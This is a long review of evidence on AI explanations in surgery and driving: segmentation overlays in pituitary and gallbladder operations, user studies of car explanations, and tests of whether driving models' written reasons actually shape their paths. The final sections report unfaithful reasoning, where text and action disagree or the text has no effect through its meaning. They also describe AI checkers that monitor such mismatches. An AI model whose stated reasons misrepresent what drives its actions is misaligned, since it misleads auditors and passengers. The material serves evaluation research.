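In the first operation, the model mistook part of a blood vessel for the sella. Surgeons fear this error most, because the outline marks the safe way in. The model outlined only the sella, but The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind* (2026) reported that the system had helped the team identify nerves and blood vessels near the tumour.

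Test scores would not have ruled this out. The sella's Dice score of 86.4% is an average over images from 13 patients, and Dice does not depend on where the errors are. The later versions also outlined the carotids, but their carotid score of 21.8% was too low for a surgeon to treat a missing outline as a sign that no carotid was there. Only 54.3% of the pixels the model marked as carotid in the test images were correct. In the operating room, carotid outlines appeared and disappeared from frame to frame despite the smoothing.

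These scores also don't describe the exact models that surgeons used. After the test, the team retrained the network on all 110 patients and then added each new trial patient to the training data. This probably improved the network, but the team could test the improvement only in the operations themselves, because no other unseen patients were left.

Nobody observed significant distraction of the surgeon, and none of the six patients had a surgical complication. This is reassuring about the second monitor, but it is weak evidence of safety in such a small group. Even if the true complication rate were 39%, all six operations would be free of complications about 5% of the time. The surgeon was also experienced, had other ways of finding the arteries, and was using the system for training, so a good result was likely whatever the outline showed.

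Ratings of surgical technique averaged 27.2 out of 30, slightly below the 28.6 in earlier operations, but the researchers did not consider the decline meaningful. They say they concentrated on the model's errors and paid less attention to cases where it might have outperformed the surgeon or improved a decision. The operations therefore show that the system can run in theatre and how it fails there, but they can't establish that it benefits patients. The team's own trust in the system was moderate (median 4.3 out of 7).

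### Independent checks during surgery

During pituitary surgery, the surgeon can compare an outline with the view through the endoscope, Doppler ultrasound and image guidance. The endoscope view is always available, and the surgeon brings years of anatomical knowledge to it. But the model uses the same video, so blood covering the edge of the sella hides it from both. Khan and colleagues (2024) note that most endoscopes give a flat picture, and that the bony landmarks vary between patients and can shift as a tumour grows. A network is also likely to go wrong in these conditions.

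An invented example shows why the surgeon's check should be independent of the model. Suppose the model's outline wrongly covers an artery in 5% of operations, and the surgeon misses one in ten of these errors. The error then gets past the surgeon in 0.5% of operations. If whatever misled the model also misleads the surgeon half the time, that rises to 2.5%.

A Doppler probe avoids this problem because it doesn't use the picture. It works in real time, but needs additional equipment and expertise. It also tests only one spot at a time, and finding no artery at one spot doesn't rule one out at the next, so it makes sense to use it where the surgeon is about to cut.

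Unlike the model or the surgeon's eyes, image guidance can show structures that the camera can't see yet. But it doesn't account for tissue that has moved since the scan, and later reports of injuries with sinus navigation suggest that navigation itself can be at fault.

The certainty display could help surgeons decide where to use these instruments. In the survey, several said that doubtful areas on a certainty map would show them where to pay more attention or use further aids. This works for mistakes in areas marked as uncertain, but a surgeon who probed only those areas would miss a wrong outline over the carotid that was marked as certain. The display is therefore better used to add checks than to skip them.

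### Gallbladder surgery and the critical view of safety

Surgeons who remove gallbladders through small incisions have a similar problem. They have to cut the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder, without injuring the common bile duct, which carries bile to the gut. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries in which a visual illusion was the primary cause in 97% of cases. Typically, the surgeon mistakes the common duct for the cystic duct and cuts it with good technique.

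To prevent this, surgeons aim for the "critical view of safety" before they cut. It has three criteria:

1. Fat and fibrous tissue no longer cover the triangle between the gallbladder, the liver and the bile duct.
2. The lower third of the gallbladder is free of the liver.
3. Two, and only two, structures enter the gallbladder.

A colleague could therefore judge whether it is safe to cut by checking three things on the same picture. This is closer to Fok and Weld's idea of a checkable answer than anything on the pituitary monitor. Pituitary surgeons have begun to copy this approach. *Critical views for safe surgical phase progression* (2026) proposes visual cues for confirming that it is safe to move from one phase of pituitary surgery to the next.

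The check works only if surgeons carry it out properly. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the critical view was recorded in writing as achieved in 72% of operations, but video review confirmed it in only 35.2%. Severe inflammation can also make the critical view unsafe or impossible to achieve.

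One kind of AI system judges whether the three criteria are met. DeepCVS, a well-known example, first outlines the anatomy and then judges the view, like the two-stage retinal system. A surgeon who disagrees with the verdict can therefore look for the mistake in the outlines. Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues ran DeepCVS and other models during three gallbladder operations in Strasbourg in November 2021, and reported this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2022). The journal version is *Early-stage clinical evaluation of real-time artificial intelligence assistance for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (2024).

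The software processed about 60 frames a second without a malfunction. The researchers overlaid its predictions on a secondary copy of the video, so the surgeons never saw them. In London, the surgeon could see the error over the carotid. Hiding the predictions protects patients from the model's mistakes while engineers measure how often it makes them, but it also means the Strasbourg operations can't show how surgeons respond to the advice.

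A later system assessed the critical view live in 40 planned operations. According to Cosma and colleagues, it recognised 33 of the 34 cases in which surgeons reported achieving the view, and all six in which they did not. The six cases give a specificity of 100%, but six out of six is weak evidence, as it was for the pituitary operations. Errors in this group are the dangerous ones, because they could lead a surgeon to go ahead too early.

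### Safe zones and danger zones

The other kind of system marks where to cut and where not to. GoNoGoNet does this by colouring safe and unsafe zones. Its Dice score for safe zones was 0.70 in its developers' own tests and 0.58 when Cosma and colleagues tested it on outside cases (they call the measure F1, which is equivalent for pixels). It found only 52% of the safe area in those outside cases, but its overall accuracy was 92% because most of the pixels were background, which is easy to classify.

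Researchers also applied GoNoGoNet to old videos, 11 with bile duct injuries and 11 without. Surgeons in the injury cases had worked more often outside the model's safe zone, which suggests that the zones are related to the risk of injury. But the movements that caused the injuries occurred in the unsafe and unclassified zones and also in the safe zone, which the model would have shown in green.

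Cosma and colleagues describe a larger drop in performance. One network scored an IoU of 0.959 on images from a public collection, then missed a lot of anatomy on images from elsewhere. Its developers had split the collection randomly by image, so nearly identical frames from one operation could appear in both the training and test sets. The pituitary team avoided this by keeping all of a patient's images in the same set.

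Sonoda and colleagues tested whether displaying a danger zone improves decisions. Their model marks the tissue below a line that treatment guidelines tell surgeons to stay above. Ten trainees watched ten-second clips from ten operations, five with the overlay and five without, and answered questions about safe incision points. They were right 58% of the time without the overlay and 90% with it. For recognising the gallbladder's surface, the figures were 70% and 92%, though the paper's discussion gives slightly different numbers.

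The improvement is large, but the test favoured the overlay, which marked the zone that the questions were about. A trainee could get many of them right by reading the picture. Sonoda and colleagues had also excluded patients with moderate or severe inflammation, whose anatomy is hardest to recognise. Cosma and colleagues describe another experiment on recorded surgery, in which overlays changed 26.9% of surgeons' answers and reviewers judged 70% of the changes to be safer.

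Sonoda and colleagues coloured the danger zone green, while GoNoGoNet uses green for safe areas, which can cause confusion. Cosma and colleagues would rather avoid any display that looks like permission to cut. They want systems to withhold their output when the image is poor or the model's confidence is low, and surgeons to infer nothing from a missing warning.

Gallbladder surgeons also have an independent check, a fluorescent dye that makes the bile ducts glow under a special camera. Like Doppler, the dye adds information that ordinary video lacks. Sonoda and colleagues note that it works less well when a stone blocks the cystic duct or inflammation has thickened the gallbladder wall, so it can fail in some of the operations where surgeons need it most.

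### Trials of live guidance

The best evidence that AI changes what surgeons do comes from coaching between operations. In a randomised trial with 18 surgeons from ten hospitals, AI-supported coaching improved ratings of their technique. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* (Corallino, Balla and colleagues, 2025) reports a rise in critical-view achievement from 11% to 78%. A surgeon reviewing a video after an operation has time to pause it, ask a colleague and reject the model's output.

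There is much less evidence on live guidance. Cosma and colleagues searched the literature up to 15 August 2026 and examined 39 reports on gallbladder systems in detail. Twenty-four described systems tested only on recorded images from the developers' own data. Six described systems that had reached the operating room, and one followed a system after hospitals had adopted it. None showed fewer bile duct injuries or randomly assigned patients or surgical teams to surgery with or without live AI.

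A trial in Toronto is designed to do this. The plan is to include ten surgeons or fellows and 50 patients at two hospitals, according to Veeva's *AI and safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*. Surgeons in the AI group see GoNoGoNet's coloured zones and written feedback from DeepCVS on the three criteria, and according to the listing on Syfrah they can switch either off at any time. The main outcome is how often surgeons achieve the critical view, as judged by experts who watch the videos without knowing each surgeon's group, according to FindATrial's *AI to improve safety during laparoscopic gallbladder removal*. BiotechHunter's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* gives July 2026 as the planned completion date.

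Blinded review is a strength because the model isn't used to evaluate itself. But the trial assigns surgeons rather than patients to the two groups, and one surgeon's five operations will resemble each other. The effective sample size is therefore closer to ten than to 50, and a few unusually careful surgeons in one group could determine the result.

It is also far too small to detect a change in the rate of major bile duct injuries, which occur in about 0.15% to 0.36% of operations. Researchers would need roughly 16,000 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.3% to 0.15%.

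## Experiments with drivers and passengers

A driver supervising an automated car has only a few seconds to steer or brake, and no instrument like the surgeon's Doppler probe for checking the AI. A passenger in a driverless taxi can see the road but can't steer or brake, so an explanation mostly affects how safe they feel and whether they ride again. Experiments with drivers can therefore measure steering and braking, while those with passengers rely mainly on questionnaires.

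### Saying what the car is doing, or why

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested 64 students with driving licences in a simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. The students drove a 12-kilometre course themselves, but the car braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, one group heard what the car was about to do ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing.

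The researchers compared six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs. Only the number of times drivers strayed over the edge of the road differed significantly. This happened 2.81 times on average with "Car is braking" alone and 1.06 times when the message also gave the reason. Among drivers who did not hear "Car is braking", hearing the reason made no difference. Koo and colleagues suggest that the announcement alone encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car, including the steering, which it wasn't handling. That is plausible, but testing six measures at the 1% level gives roughly a 6% chance of at least one false positive.

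Drivers rated the car as more helpful and reliable when they heard the reason, and they liked the reason alone best. Hearing both parts went with the safest steering, but drivers also felt most anxious, annoyed and frustrated when they heard both. Koo's dissertation, *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, adds two experiments with a visual display in a real car on public roads. Across all four experiments, drivers strongly preferred being kept informed, but too much information overwhelmed them.

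All the messages in the simulator were true. If the car had missed an obstacle, the driver would have received no message, so the experiment does not cover the failure in which the driver matters most.

### Taking over from the car

Some automated cars let the driver look away until the car alerts them to take over. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) tested whether a display that explains the situation helps at that moment. The 64 participants in a driving simulator did not take over significantly faster with the explanatory display than with a basic one, but they steered more steadily, with 58% less variation in steering angle and 46% less in sideways speed. Trust and perceived safety also rose sharply.

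An eye-tracking study, *From Black Box to Transparency* (2025), tested three displays on 29 people in a simulated automated car that they could stop with a brake pedal. The simplest display showed only the road. The standard one added speed and navigation. The most detailed one also drew the car's planned path on the windscreen and showed camera views, laser-scanner data and a segmentation of the scene on a side screen.

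Participants' pupils were smaller with the richest display than with the standard one, which the study interprets as lower mental load. But how often, how long and how hard they braked did not differ significantly between displays. About 38% of participants braked at least once with each of the simpler displays and 28% with the richest, a difference of three people. The ratings are harder to interpret because the abstract reports that the richest display increased perceived usefulness, while the results section gives the standard display the highest average.

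### Showing passengers what the car recognises

An obvious way to explain a car's view of the road to passengers is to show them its segmentation, so that the image-processing component's output is itself the explanation. *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments that tested this by having people watch videos from inside a car.

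In the first experiment, 32 people watched a simulated ride five times, once without any overlay. In the other four versions, colours marked either road users alone or road users and traffic signs, on the windscreen view or on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard. Participants had less mental load and more trust with the windscreen overlay than with the tablet. When the windscreen overlay included signs, they also had a better sense of the situation than with no overlay. Their trust was higher too (5.17 against 4.29), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The simulator coloured every object perfectly, which no real network does.

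In the second experiment, forty-one people watched a ride of about three and a half minutes along a real street in the busy centre of Ulm, once plain and once with colours from one of the best segmentation networks of the time. The colours flickered and were sometimes wrong.

| Average rating | Plain video | With segmentation | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the situation | 16.61 | 21.02 | Yes |
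| Trust | 3.31 | 3.32 | No |
| Mental load | 8.05 | 8.85 | No |

The rise in awareness means that people thought they understood the situation better. The researchers did not test whether viewers noticed more pedestrians or predicted more accurately what would happen next.

Average trust did not change, but the overlay may have raised some participants' trust and lowered others'. One participant wrote that the overlay "made me realize, how bad the recognition still works" and that they had trusted the system too much without it. On average, though, participants rated the car's ability to recognise things higher with the overlay than without. Researchers would have to compare ratings between scenes the network segmented well and scenes it segmented badly to find out whether the overlay calibrated trust.

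An overlay like this accurately shows what a segmentation network produced, but in this experiment the network processed a video recorded on a phone and had no part in driving the car. Even in a car that uses such a network to drive, the overlay would leave out the other sensors and the path-planning software. A passenger who sees a pedestrian without any colour has found a segmentation mistake, but the car may still brake because its radar detected the pedestrian.

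The flicker was partly intentional, because it showed where the network's output kept changing. One participant wanted as little of it as possible. A steadier overlay would be more pleasant to watch but would hide some of the network's uncertainty.

Some additions to the display work less well. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) found that people liked forecasts of other road users' behaviour less than displays of what the car had detected or planned. When people disliked a display, they also rated the car's abilities lower. A later comparison by Colley's group, *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026), found that showing the car's own planned path raised trust, while showing other road users' predicted paths raised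 mental load.

*Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) examined how people's responses to an imperfect overlay change as they get used to it. Fifty people watched two eight-minute rides a day for three days. Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third. Perceived safety also rose, but awareness of the situation did not change significantly. Nobody watched the rides without the overlay, so trust may have grown because six rides had passed without an accident. The network did not become more reliable over the three days, so the increase in trust was an improvement only if people had trusted it too little at first.

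Jansen and colleagues also describe a 2022 study by Woide and colleagues, in which a display of detected vehicles increased people's trust only when they could check it against the road. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about checkable answers. Passengers can easily check such a display, since anyone can see whether there is a van ahead, but they are much less able to use what they find.

### Wrong explanations from a car that drives well

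Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested what passengers conclude when a car drives well but gives a wrong explanation. In an online study, 232 people in the United States watched simulated rides of 10 to 30 seconds, with hazards such as a tyre failure or a car running a red light. Each person saw nine situations in three versions, which differed only in the explanation the car gave on its dashboard and in speech.

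For a car slowing down for a pedestrian, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A version with the wrong reason replaced the pedestrian with a cyclist. The version with both the action and the reason wrong described the car as merging right because of a cyclist.

| Average response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
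| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The result in the last row surprised the researchers because the driving had not changed. Confidence fell further when the announced action would have caused a crash if carried out. People's general trust in automated cars was about the same before and after the experiment, although they felt they understood the cars' decisions less well afterwards.

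Passengers may be right to lose confidence in the driving when an explanation is wrong. If a car calls a pedestrian a cyclist because it misidentified them on camera, the same weakness could affect the driving next time, but the error is little evidence about the driving if a separate program wrote the wrong word. A passenger can't tell which of these happened, and finding out whether the explanation plays any part in the driving requires tests on the model itself.

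These errors were also easy to spot, because a pedestrian is clearly not a cyclist and each participant saw the correct version of the same scene at some point. Doctors in the X-ray experiments had no such advantage when a fluent sentence supported a wrong diagnosis. Kaufman and colleagues did not include rides without an explanation, or rides in which a sensible explanation accompanied bad driving. Their results therefore show that wrong explanations reduce passengers' confidence in a car, but not whether accurate explanations are better than none or could lead passengers to trust a car that drives badly.

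### Choosing between two explanations

Developers often evaluate explanations by asking people which they prefer. *UniDrive* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that watches a short driving video, names the main hazard, draws a box around it and suggests what to do. Twenty-five licensed drivers, aged 20 to 32, compared the model's explanations for 30 difficult scenes with those of Video-LLAMA, an earlier model that describes videos. For each scene, they chose the better explanation on three criteria.

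| Criterion | Chose UniDrive | Chose Video-LLAMA | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More useful for a safe decision | 74.7% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| Describes the scene more precisely | 76.8% | 18.8% | 4.4% |
| Would trust more in their own car | 82.0% | 12.9% | 5.1% |

This is good evidence that people like UniDrive's explanations better than Video-LLAMA's. It doesn't show that UniDrive's explanations are good enough to rely on, since the better of two explanations can still be wrong. The drivers also made no driving decisions, so "useful" means that they expected the explanation to be useful. Drivers chose UniDrive on trust more often than on precision, so in at least 5% of comparisons a driver would have trusted it more without judging it more precise. Surgeons' ratings of displays have the same limitation.

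A preference test can miss errors like one that UniDrive made. A pedestrian was walking in the car's own lane, but UniDrive picked out a large vehicle parked on the right and advised moving slightly and passing. The box around the vehicle let a viewer confirm that it was there, but to find the error, the viewer had to search the rest of the road for something more dangerous. A stronger test would mix such failures with correct explanations, ask drivers whether to brake, and include a group that sees the road without explanations.

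### Reading at 100 kilometres an hour

The 25 drivers also did not have to control a car while they read. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres a second. The distances below assume that people read four words a second and a voice speaks two and a half.

| Message | Distance while reading | Distance while listening |
|---|---|---|
| "Obstacle ahead" | 14 m | 22 m |
| "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." | 49 m | 78 m |
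| An explanation of 20 words | 139 m | 222 m |

The main consequence for a passenger is that the explanation may arrive after the event it describes, but a driver who reads it loses time needed to act. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment at Delft in which a car travelling at 100 km/h asked the driver to take control 7 seconds, or about 194 metres, before it would hit an obstacle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across studies, during which a car at that speed travels 76 metres.

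A driver who takes over immediately has 119 metres left to brake, but one who first reads the seven-word sentence about the pedestrian has only 70. Stopping takes about 55 metres with firm braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, and 77 metres on a wet road, at 5 metres per second squared. On the wet road, the driver who read the sentence first would therefore hit the obstacle. Many drivers would look up before finishing the sentence, but some would take much longer than average to respond. Average response times in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

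Short messages and markings on the windscreen are better suited to driving because they don't draw the driver's eyes away from the road. Longer explanations can wait until afterwards. In *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving* (2025), 46 people in a simulator received text messages after the car had taken control from them, and the messages affected how they responded. An explanation at that point may prepare a driver for the next intervention, but it can't help them judge the one that has just happened.

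A quick takeover isn't necessarily safe. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier research in which mental load and understanding of the situation also affected how well drivers took over. The steadier steering with the explanatory display could therefore matter even though drivers took over no faster.

### Simulators, videos and real roads

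Simulators let researchers stage the same emergency for every driver without hurting anyone. But the drivers know that a crash would be harmless, and emergencies are frequent. In the Delft experiment, the takeover request came 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began. A driver on a motorway might wait hours for one, so their attention may lapse, as a doctor's may when a system is rarely wrong. According to the review of takeover times, times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

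Video studies are further from real driving, because viewers don't feel the car brake and risk nothing when they say they would rely on it. Participants also tend to be young. They were 18 to 27 in the experiment by Koo and colleagues and averaged 23.6 in the one by Kaufman and colleagues, so the results may not apply to older people, who may react more slowly.

Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, criticise earlier research for relying on surveys, simulators and staged set-ups, including too many technology enthusiasts and neglecting passengers. They studied 144 people in automated vehicles in real traffic, recording brain activity, heartbeat, breathing, video, voice and vehicle data. Such recordings can help researchers detect when a passenger becomes tense, but a calm passenger may not have noticed that the car misread the road.

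## Tests of driving models that explain themselves in words

A vision-language-action driving model takes in camera images, writes a short reason for what the car should do, and produces a path for it to follow. The chip maker NVIDIA publishes a widely studied family of these models called Alpamayo. NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026) promotes them partly by saying that their explanations enable "transparency and safety auditing". Auditors can use the explanations for this only if the explanations describe what determined the path. Passengers can't check whether they do, even if a wrong explanation makes them lose confidence in the car. Researchers can test this by changing the images or the text and running the model again.

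### From camera images to a reason and a path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first model in the family, which works like this:

1. Several cameras supply recent images, and the car supplies a record of its own motion. Software converts both into tokens, the small units that a language model processes.
2. A vision-language model, which NVIDIA had trained to answer questions about images, writes the reasoning text, usually one sentence.
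3. A second network produces a path of 64 points, one for each tenth of a second, with a position and heading for each. The path covers the next 6.4 seconds.
4. The car starts to follow the path, and the model soon writes a new reason and produces a new path.

In terms of probabilities, steps 2 and 3 are

P(text, path | images, motion) = P(text | images, motion) × P(path | text, images, motion)

The last factor includes the images as well as the text. Training can therefore produce a model whose path depends almost entirely on the images and the car's motion, even though the model writes the text first. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes the reasoning as "correctly reflected" in the path, but the design allows this without guaranteeing it.

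NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only a path. Learning to write reasons may well improve a model's driving, but that doesn't show that a particular sentence explains the path produced with it.

According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, Alpamayo-R1 is now called Alpamayo 1 and has two successors, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 Super. The tests below cover only Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5.

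### Earlier explanations of driving networks

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, studied a network that computed a steering angle from camera images and produced an attention map showing the parts of the image it weighted most. Some of those parts had no real effect on the steering, so Kim and Canny masked each highlighted region in turn, ran the network again and kept only the regions whose removal changed the steering angle. They called this causal filtering. It resembles the deletion tests on heat maps, but it tests each region for the individual image.

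The next step was text explanations, such as those people wrote for drivers' behaviour in BDD-X, a 2018 dataset. These explanations are easier to understand than an attention map, but they explain why a human driver braked or turned. A model that learns to imitate them may choose its own path for other reasons.

*Alpamayo-R1* criticises later datasets for vague advice to be cautious and for irrelevant causes such as sunny weather. Some labels mention events from later in the video, which the driver could not have known about. NVIDIA's own labels link a specific decision to evidence visible at the time. These labels explain the recorded driving better, but that does not show that they also explain the model's driving.

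### Three checks on one sentence

Suppose a car approaches a crossing, displays "slow down for the pedestrian" and slows down. Someone watching can confirm that there is a pedestrian and that the car is slowing. But there is also a red light just beyond the crossing, and the car may have slowed for that.

To find out, an engineer has to run an experiment, such as erasing the pedestrian from the images and running the model again. If the car speeds up, the pedestrian mattered. If it slows exactly as before, the pedestrian was not necessary, although the pedestrian and the light might each have been enough. The engineer can also keep the images and change the text to "the road is clear, keep your speed". If the path stays the same, that change of meaning did not affect it.

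These experiments can give different answers. The pedestrian in the images might cause both the braking and the sentence, so the sentence would be true without influencing the path. Similarly, a passenger can correctly explain why the driver braked without having influenced the driver. The text might also control the path but be false, so that the car brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there.

### Whether the objects are there

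In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) had human annotators check 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives. The annotators first judged the text without using the path. They counted a reason as reliable if the images supported it, the suggested manoeuvre was safe, and the manoeuvre followed from the reason.

Of the 150 reasons tested, 100 were found reliable. Of the other 50, 43 cited something the images did not support, such as a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. Reasons for following another vehicle were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. Judging whether there is a gap in the next lane is harder than seeing a car in front.

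The scenes were chosen for variety, so these rates don't describe ordinary driving. One annotator made most of the judgements alone, although a second agreed on nine of the ten reasons they both assessed.

A correct description of a scene does not prove that the model used the image. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) introduced DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions and answers about driving scenes. They tested 12 vision-language models with clean images, with images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog, water on the lens or lost frames, and with no image at all. The models scored about as well without images as with clean ones.

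Guessing explains much of this. In the dataset used to build DriveBench, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's next movement, so a model could score well by always giving that answer. Xie and colleagues balanced the answers better in DriveBench, but the models could still draw on general knowledge and hints in the questions. Common scoring methods, including scoring by another language model, often failed to detect the invented answers. The models also mentioned damage to an image only when asked about it.

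DriveBench tested how well models answer questions, not how well they drive. Newer results suggest that stronger models do use the images, though not in much detail. In *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), the accuracy of the three strongest models fell by 11 to 17 percentage points without images but by only 1 to 4 points with damaged ones. A weaker model's accuracy hardly changed in either case. So an explanation such as "slow down for traffic ahead" could be right on a foggy road even if the model had guessed.

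### Whether the path matches the words

Yu and colleagues next compared the 100 reliable reasons with the paths. The path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre in 26 cases, so only 74 of the original 150 outputs passed both checks. Mismatched paths were unsafe more often (7 of 26) than matching ones (2 of 74).

It can be hard to check by eye whether the text matches the path. In one case, the text said to move slightly left around a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road bent right. Relative to the centre of its lane, the car did move left as stated, from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left. Someone in the car would see the bend, but an auditor with only the path's coordinates would need a map of the lane.

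In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala analysed 300 outputs from Alpamayo-R1 in 100 scenes and found an average consistency of 48.3% between reasoning and action. The car continued in 37.9% of the cases where the text said it would stop. According to Yu and colleagues, that analysis used keywords and simple rules about motion. When they built their own rule-based checker, 13 of its 22 alarms were false. Their rules were different, but rules of this kind can evidently exaggerate the problem.

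The other result comes from *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026). When Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would go left or right, its path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. The figure for Alpamayo-R1 was 59 of 121. But the researchers took the direction from the path's endpoint and describe no correction for bends in the road, which can easily shift the endpoint more than a small move within a lane does. Some of these mismatches may therefore be like the rubbish bin case.

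A computer can do this check while the car drives. Yu and colleagues gave several AI models the text, the path and the car's position in its lane. Claude Opus 5.5 caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms. But speed is an obstacle. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was slightly less accurate, took 3.75 seconds per check, and Alpamayo would produce about 38 paths in that time. A third model took only a tenth of a second but raised 22 false alarms.

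### Whether the words change the path

A model's reasoning text and path could still match because they have a common cause. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment in which disturbing Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs changed the path 5.3 times as much when the reasoning text also changed as when it stayed the same. A change in the text may therefore be a useful sign of trouble, but the disturbance could have affected the text and the path separately.

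In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of the same vision-language model on about 50,000 examples they compiled from real drives. Most versions received the car's current motion, recent positions and route as text. The researchers also tried removing this text from training.

| What the model had | Driving score over 3 seconds (out of 100) |
|---|---|
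| Images, motion and route, with written reasoning | 92.4 |
| Images, motion and route, without reasoning | 92.6 |
| Motion and route only, without images or reasoning | 92.5 |
| Images only, with written reasoning | 79.2 |

A model given no images drove as well in this test as one that received images and wrote reasons. Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning is a by-product of training and does not produce the planned path, which they call the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. Another explanation is that the test was too easy. Over three seconds, a car can often continue as before, so even a model capable of good reasoning may not score higher by using it.

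Song and colleagues compared models with different training, which shows whether a model needs reasoning text to score well. Manalu and colleagues object that this comparison doesn't show whether a finished model's path depends on what its text says. To test that, researchers have to keep the model and the images the same and replace the text.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models that explain themselves in words in a driving simulator. One of them, ORION, looked trustworthy at first because its stated intention to speed up, slow down or keep going matched its action at least 74% of the time in every type of scene. The researchers then took a text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road.

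| Inserted text | Steps at which the predicted path became shorter | Average change in distance covered in 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The original text | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

ORION's text affected its path, but apparently not through the text's meaning. Anyone who had only compared the text with the driving would have concluded that the meaning did affect the path.

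Alpamayo 1.5 showed the reverse pattern. Its words and actions often disagreed, but its path responded to the meaning of inserted text. The disagreement arose partly because it braked early and then crept forward while its text still said to slow down. After 5.9 seconds on an empty road, the vehicle had travelled 14.9 metres less than usual if the inserted text mentioned a pedestrian and 20.1 metres less if it mentioned a car. Nguyen and colleagues caution that these effects are probably upper limits, because NVIDIA trained the model on real footage and the unfamiliar simulated images may have made it rely more on the text.

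### Changing the reason on real footage

Manalu and colleagues avoided that problem by testing Alpamayo on 349 events from real drives. They also tested AutoVLA on these events and a second dataset, and ORION on only the second dataset. They had a language model change the meaning of each reason, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". In other runs, they deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless tokens.

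Even a harmless rewording can shift the path a little, so they subtracted that shift:

effect = D(path after the edit, original path) − D(path after rewording, original path)

Here D is the average distance between corresponding points on two paths. If changing the meaning moves the path by 0.9 metres and rewording moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect is 0.6 metres. For comparison, the researchers also blanked out all the cameras. The table gives the results on real drives, and ORION's results come from the second dataset.

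| Model | Text deleted | Meaning changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

The paths of AutoVLA and ORION depended more on whether there was any text than on its meaning. Changing the meaning of ORION's text moved its path no more than rewording it did, which is consistent with the shuffled-word experiment. AutoVLA's results give another reason not to rely on matches between text and path. On the second dataset, its path ended on the side stated in the text in 187 of 202 scenes, yet changing the text's meaning had little effect. AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, which could determine both the text and the path.

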